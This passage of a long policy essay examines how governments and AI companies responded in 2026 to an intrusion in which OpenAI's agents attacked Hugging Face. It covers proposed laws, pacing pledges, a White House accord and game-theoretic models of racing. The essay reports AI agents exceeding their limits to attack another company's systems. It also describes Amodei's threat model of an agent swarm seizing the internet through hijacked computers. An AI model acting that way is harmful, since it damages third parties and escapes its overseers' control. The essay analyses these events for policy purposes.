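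The other bill, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's AI Kill Switch Act, contains the shutdown requirement that Klonick criticised. Mowshowitz supports it but notes that the maximum fine, about $20 million a day, is affordable for a company that would otherwise have to stop selling its model. The bill's coverage also depends on a model's past revenue, so a new product would start out exempt. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further, with a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development.

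Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, and his announcement drew 173.8 million views, according to Le Recul's *Anthropic veut ralentir l'IA* (2026). Four days later the head of the company called for a slowdown himself. Amodei (2026) gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI has begun to speed up the building of its successors, and the intrusion showed what a swarm of agents might attempt. He worries that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

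Amodei proposes that each company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Anthropic promised to do so immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with government help where competition law prevents such agreements. Governments would also seek agreements with China and other authoritarian states. Amodei stresses that limiting the pace does not mean halting development. He also thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones available then.

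Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would match the commitment, and Elon Musk agreed too, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. President Trump did not agree. On September 13 he said guardrails were possible but blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen", and added that "whoever wins with AI wins."

The next day, Trump posted that the warnings were part of a "sick conspiracy" and that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). He then phoned Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, during an on-stage interview in Los Angeles and told the audience that fear of an AI takeover was a "hoax".

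Huang's answer to AI's dangers was openness. In July he had used his first post on Twitter to share an open letter in favour of open-weight models, which supporters say are safer. Mowshowitz replies that openness makes software safer when many people can inspect the code, but that this mostly doesn't apply to model weights. Huang's position is about who should have AI, so it doesn't answer Amodei's question of how fast to build it.

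On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its main commitments as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Webindia123, *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars*, 2026).

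Mark Zuckerberg had not signed the July letter, though Meta's chief scientist had. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), Zuckerberg said at the White House that the companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and controls, and he stressed the need for public confidence in the technology. The article also reports that the White House was considering making the commitments legally binding.

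Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

Since August 2 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Euronews reported in October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, perhaps that month. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers tests like these, which could hinder the investigations.

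In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators, limit how far AI may improve itself, and govern the pace of development. Meanwhile, Anthropic would try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it for research into making future models more capable.

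Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He had compared the September essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Anthropic's models might be enough to reach an extremely dangerous level. Six waiting periods would then add at most 84 days, and probably fewer, since researchers could keep working with the previous model.

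### What was in force by December

| Measure | Legal force in early December 2026 | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January | Before the intrusion |
| European powers over general-purpose models | In force since August | Before the intrusion |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Before the intrusion |
| Executive order of September 29 | Binding on federal agencies, but only about wording | After |
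| White House accord | Voluntary | After |
| OpenAI's pause in training | Voluntary | After |
| Anthropic's evaluators and waiting period | Voluntary | After |
| FRONTIER Act, AI Kill Switch Act and the proposed ban on superintelligence | Not law | After, though the FRONTIER Act builds on state laws |

Every binding safety rule in the table predates the intrusion. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the executive order makes "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI. The order does nothing to make AI safer. OpenAI published a detailed account of what went wrong, but Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* notes that American law did not require it to publish that much.

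The American government had the means to do more. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the government could already require American companies to slow down, and would need little time to set this up. In June, the government had made Anthropic withdraw two models within days.

### How much of this did the intrusion cause?

Some of the activity after July would have happened anyway. By June, OpenAI had already called for national safety rules in *A blueprint for a federal framework*. Amodei published a policy essay that month which, according to Ojha's *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, argued for testing the most advanced models, among other things. In 2025, more than 50,000 people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

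It is harder to tell whether an incident prompted the July letter. It appeared a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but the signatories do not mention the intrusion. They write that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to control it. They might have written the same letter if the intrusion had not happened, although fewer people might have signed.

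Altman said the intrusion caused OpenAI's pause in training, and it almost certainly did, because the company had little to gain by inventing this. When Lieu introduced his bill, he cited the intrusion and weak safeguards on two Anthropic models. Amodei names the intrusion as one of his two reasons, so it probably affected the timing and tone of his essay, though he might have reached the same conclusion from the speed of progress alone. The date when the European Commission got its powers was fixed long before the intrusion, but the intrusion and the similar cases at Anthropic seem to have given it a reason to use them.

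There is no good evidence that the intrusion slowed AI development as a whole. OpenAI delayed some training, but Amodei wrote in his November essay that "everything is happening faster". Nobody can say how fast development would have gone without the intrusion, so a small effect is possible.

Birkland's research helps explain the result. The members of Congress who moved quickest could borrow from state law or had a simple idea that fitted in 15 pages. Nobody had a worked-out plan for pacing the whole industry, which is why the July signatories asked for help developing one. Policy groups have since begun to write such plans, which will matter most after the next accident if Birkland is right. The think tank IFP, for example, recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. The Center for American Progress proposes that the two countries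 share how they use testing and restrictions to pace development.

### Do the companies want a slowdown for themselves?

Trump asked why chief executives would seek rules that could cripple their own companies. One answer is that they believe what they say. Trump's adviser David Sacks blames the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that September's warnings were a coordinated "psyop". Platformer reports a more ordinary accusation from some investors, that the leading companies want regulations that would protect them from smaller rivals and open models.

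Some facts give grounds for suspicion. Anthropic was preparing what Le Recul describes as the largest share sale in history when Amodei published his September essay. Le Recul reports that a public relations agency was arranging Coxon's interviews the day after the resignation, although Coxon had claimed to have worked with nobody. Altman acknowledged in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that OpenAI helped shape the wording of the July letter. Yet Mowshowitz describes OpenAI as a main funder of Leading the Future, a lobbying group that campaigns against people it calls doomers.

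Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is convenient for a company near the front. But someone who honestly believed that AI is dangerous, and that one company stopping alone would achieve nothing, would propose the same thing, so the proposal is weak evidence about the motive. The motive also matters less than it seems. Coxon's use of an agency, for instance, has no bearing on whether AI companies are taking unacceptable risks.

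A better test is what burdens a company accepts for itself. Giving outsiders the same access as an employee reduces Anthropic's secrecy and risks embarrassing it, which counts in its favour. A 14-day wait is a very small burden. In October a draft bill leaked from Anthropic, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. The charge of regulatory capture is strongest for this bill, since it would have replaced rules already in force with ones Anthropic had helped to write.

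The executives are also taking a legal risk. In September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI down. The consumers built their complaint from the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Competition law normally protects customers from rivals who agree to hold back a product. Whether or not the suit succeeds, it gives chief executives a reason to say less about slowing down.

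### Why a warning shot may leave the race unchanged

The economist David Tan thinks an accident alone, however frightening, will not make competitors more careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two countries racing to deploy artificial general intelligence. Whoever deploys first wins nearly everything if the system is under control, but if it isn't, both countries suffer the same catastrophe.

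Suppose the prize is worth 100 units, a country loses 10 by deploying, and there is a 50 percent chance that the system is under control. Each country would lose 200 in a catastrophe. The country that goes first can expect to gain 50 from the prize, lose 100 from the risk of catastrophe and lose 10 from deployment, a net loss of 60. The country that waits gets no prize but faces the same risk, so it can expect to lose 100. Both countries can expect to lose, but the one that goes first can expect to lose 40 units less.

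If the catastrophe were ten times worse, going first would mean an expected loss of 960 and coming second a loss of 1,000. The difference would still be 40, because the larger catastrophe would hurt both countries equally. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. If an accident persuades both governments that a catastrophe would be far worse than they had thought, it gives neither of them a reason to let the other go first.

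Fear of a catastrophe can even speed countries up. Suppose each country thinks it has a 50 percent chance of controlling its own system but that its rival has only a 40 percent chance. Going first is then better by 60 units in the milder case and by 240 in the worse one. The more a government fears a catastrophe, the more it wants the safer country to win, and each government thinks its own country is safer. Amodei's statement that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" has some of this logic.

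The model makes strong assumptions. It compares going first with coming second, and leaves out the possibility that neither country deploys. If neither did, both would lose nothing in the example, which is better than losing 60. A 2025 RAND study by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon found that mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that they model the choice before a race begins, while he models the choice when the rival is already accelerating. The two results are compatible, and both fit the middle range of Grace's game, where each country does what it expects the other to do. An accident could therefore help bring about restraint if it changed what each government expects its rival to do.

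Tan also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. If the loser could expect half the prize, there would be no advantage in going first. The prize has been shared so far, since several companies sell models of similar strength. But Trump's remark that "whoever wins with AI wins" shows that a president can still believe the winner takes everything.

Tan's argument about warning shots has a more basic limit. He assumes that an accident makes people expect a worse catastrophe, but it may instead make them think a catastrophe is more likely, and that change does not cancel out when they compare deploying with waiting. If the chance of controlling the system falls from 50 to 5 percent, the expected prize is only 5 units, less than the 10-unit cost of deploying, so waiting becomes better. People learned more from the Hugging Face intrusion about how hard agents are to control than about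 how bad extinction would be. But their estimate of control has to fall a long way before waiting is better, since at 40 percent going first is still better by 30 units.

Tan does think an accident could lead to restraint if it prompted governments to change the payoffs. They could make a developer deposit money that it would lose by deploying a system without independent safety certification, or require the winner to share its gains. To remove the problem completely, the deposit would have to be twice what a catastrophe would cost each country. Tan admits nobody could pay that, but a smaller deposit would still help. None of the measures adopted by December 2026 did either. Tan, drawing on economics, and Birkland, drawing on history, agree that an accident changes little unless somebody uses it to change the rules.

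### Accidents as a reason for more AI

People can also use an accident to argue for more AI, as Delangue did when he requested money and models for defenders. Scott Alexander considers this a skilful reversal, because people who dislike open models often fear that someone will use them for hacking. Amodei likewise writes that AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

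The argument is sound for models that already exist, since attackers will use them. It is weaker as a reason to build stronger models, because those can also help attackers who get access to them or copy them. Each new defence may then create a need for another. Altman used the same concern to argue for slowing down, saying that companies may have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" against new abilities. A faster race gives defenders less time to install what they already have.

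### Should the camps swap policies?

If accidents turn the public against a technology, accelerationists have a reason to want precautions. The forum post *PauseAI and E/Acc Should Switch Sides* argues that public opinion determines policy and that visible disasters determine public opinion, as Chernobyl did for nuclear power. It concludes that anyone who wants decades of fast progress should accept some caution now, to avoid a disaster that would lead to a much longer slowdown.

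The other half of the argument is that safety measures against everyday faults might prevent the minor disasters that would alarm people, while developers continue towards the major one. The writer compares this to equipping a car for rough ground so that it can "drive more smoothly off a cliff". On that reasoning, people who fear extinction should want careless development now, in the hope of an early warning.

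The writer then reveals that the post is a joke and warns against such clever schemes. One reader rejected the advice to doomers but agreed that accelerationists should accept a delay now if it leads to stronger AI later. That reader is right to separate the two. Precautions protect people even if the prediction about public opinion is wrong, so an accelerationist who follows the advice risks losing only some speed. A doomer who encouraged carelessness would be risking other people's lives in the hope that an accident would be large enough to change policy but small enough to survive. That is a poor gamble, because even an accident that alarmed the industry's own leaders produced no new binding safety rule in the months after July.

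The months after July also support the accelerationist half less clearly than they seem to. Better monitoring might have prevented the intrusion, which led to bills, protests and calls for a slowdown that an accelerationist would have preferred to avoid. But Trump could dismiss it without changing course. The prediction of a long slowdown depends on a disaster that hurts many people, and another reader of the post points out that even Chernobyl is an imperfect precedent, because it was an accident in civilian nuclear power, not the arms race.

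An accelerationist might conclude that talking about AI's dangers is the problem. Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema, has argued in the magazine that admitting danger raises public anxiety. It probably does, at least in the short run, since people have good reason to worry when the head of an AI company says its industry is moving too fast. But saying nothing stops helping once something goes wrong. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, so OpenAI could not have kept the event secret. If OpenAI had concealed its part after finding out, people would have had a cover-up to worry about as well as an accident, as they did with Cruise.
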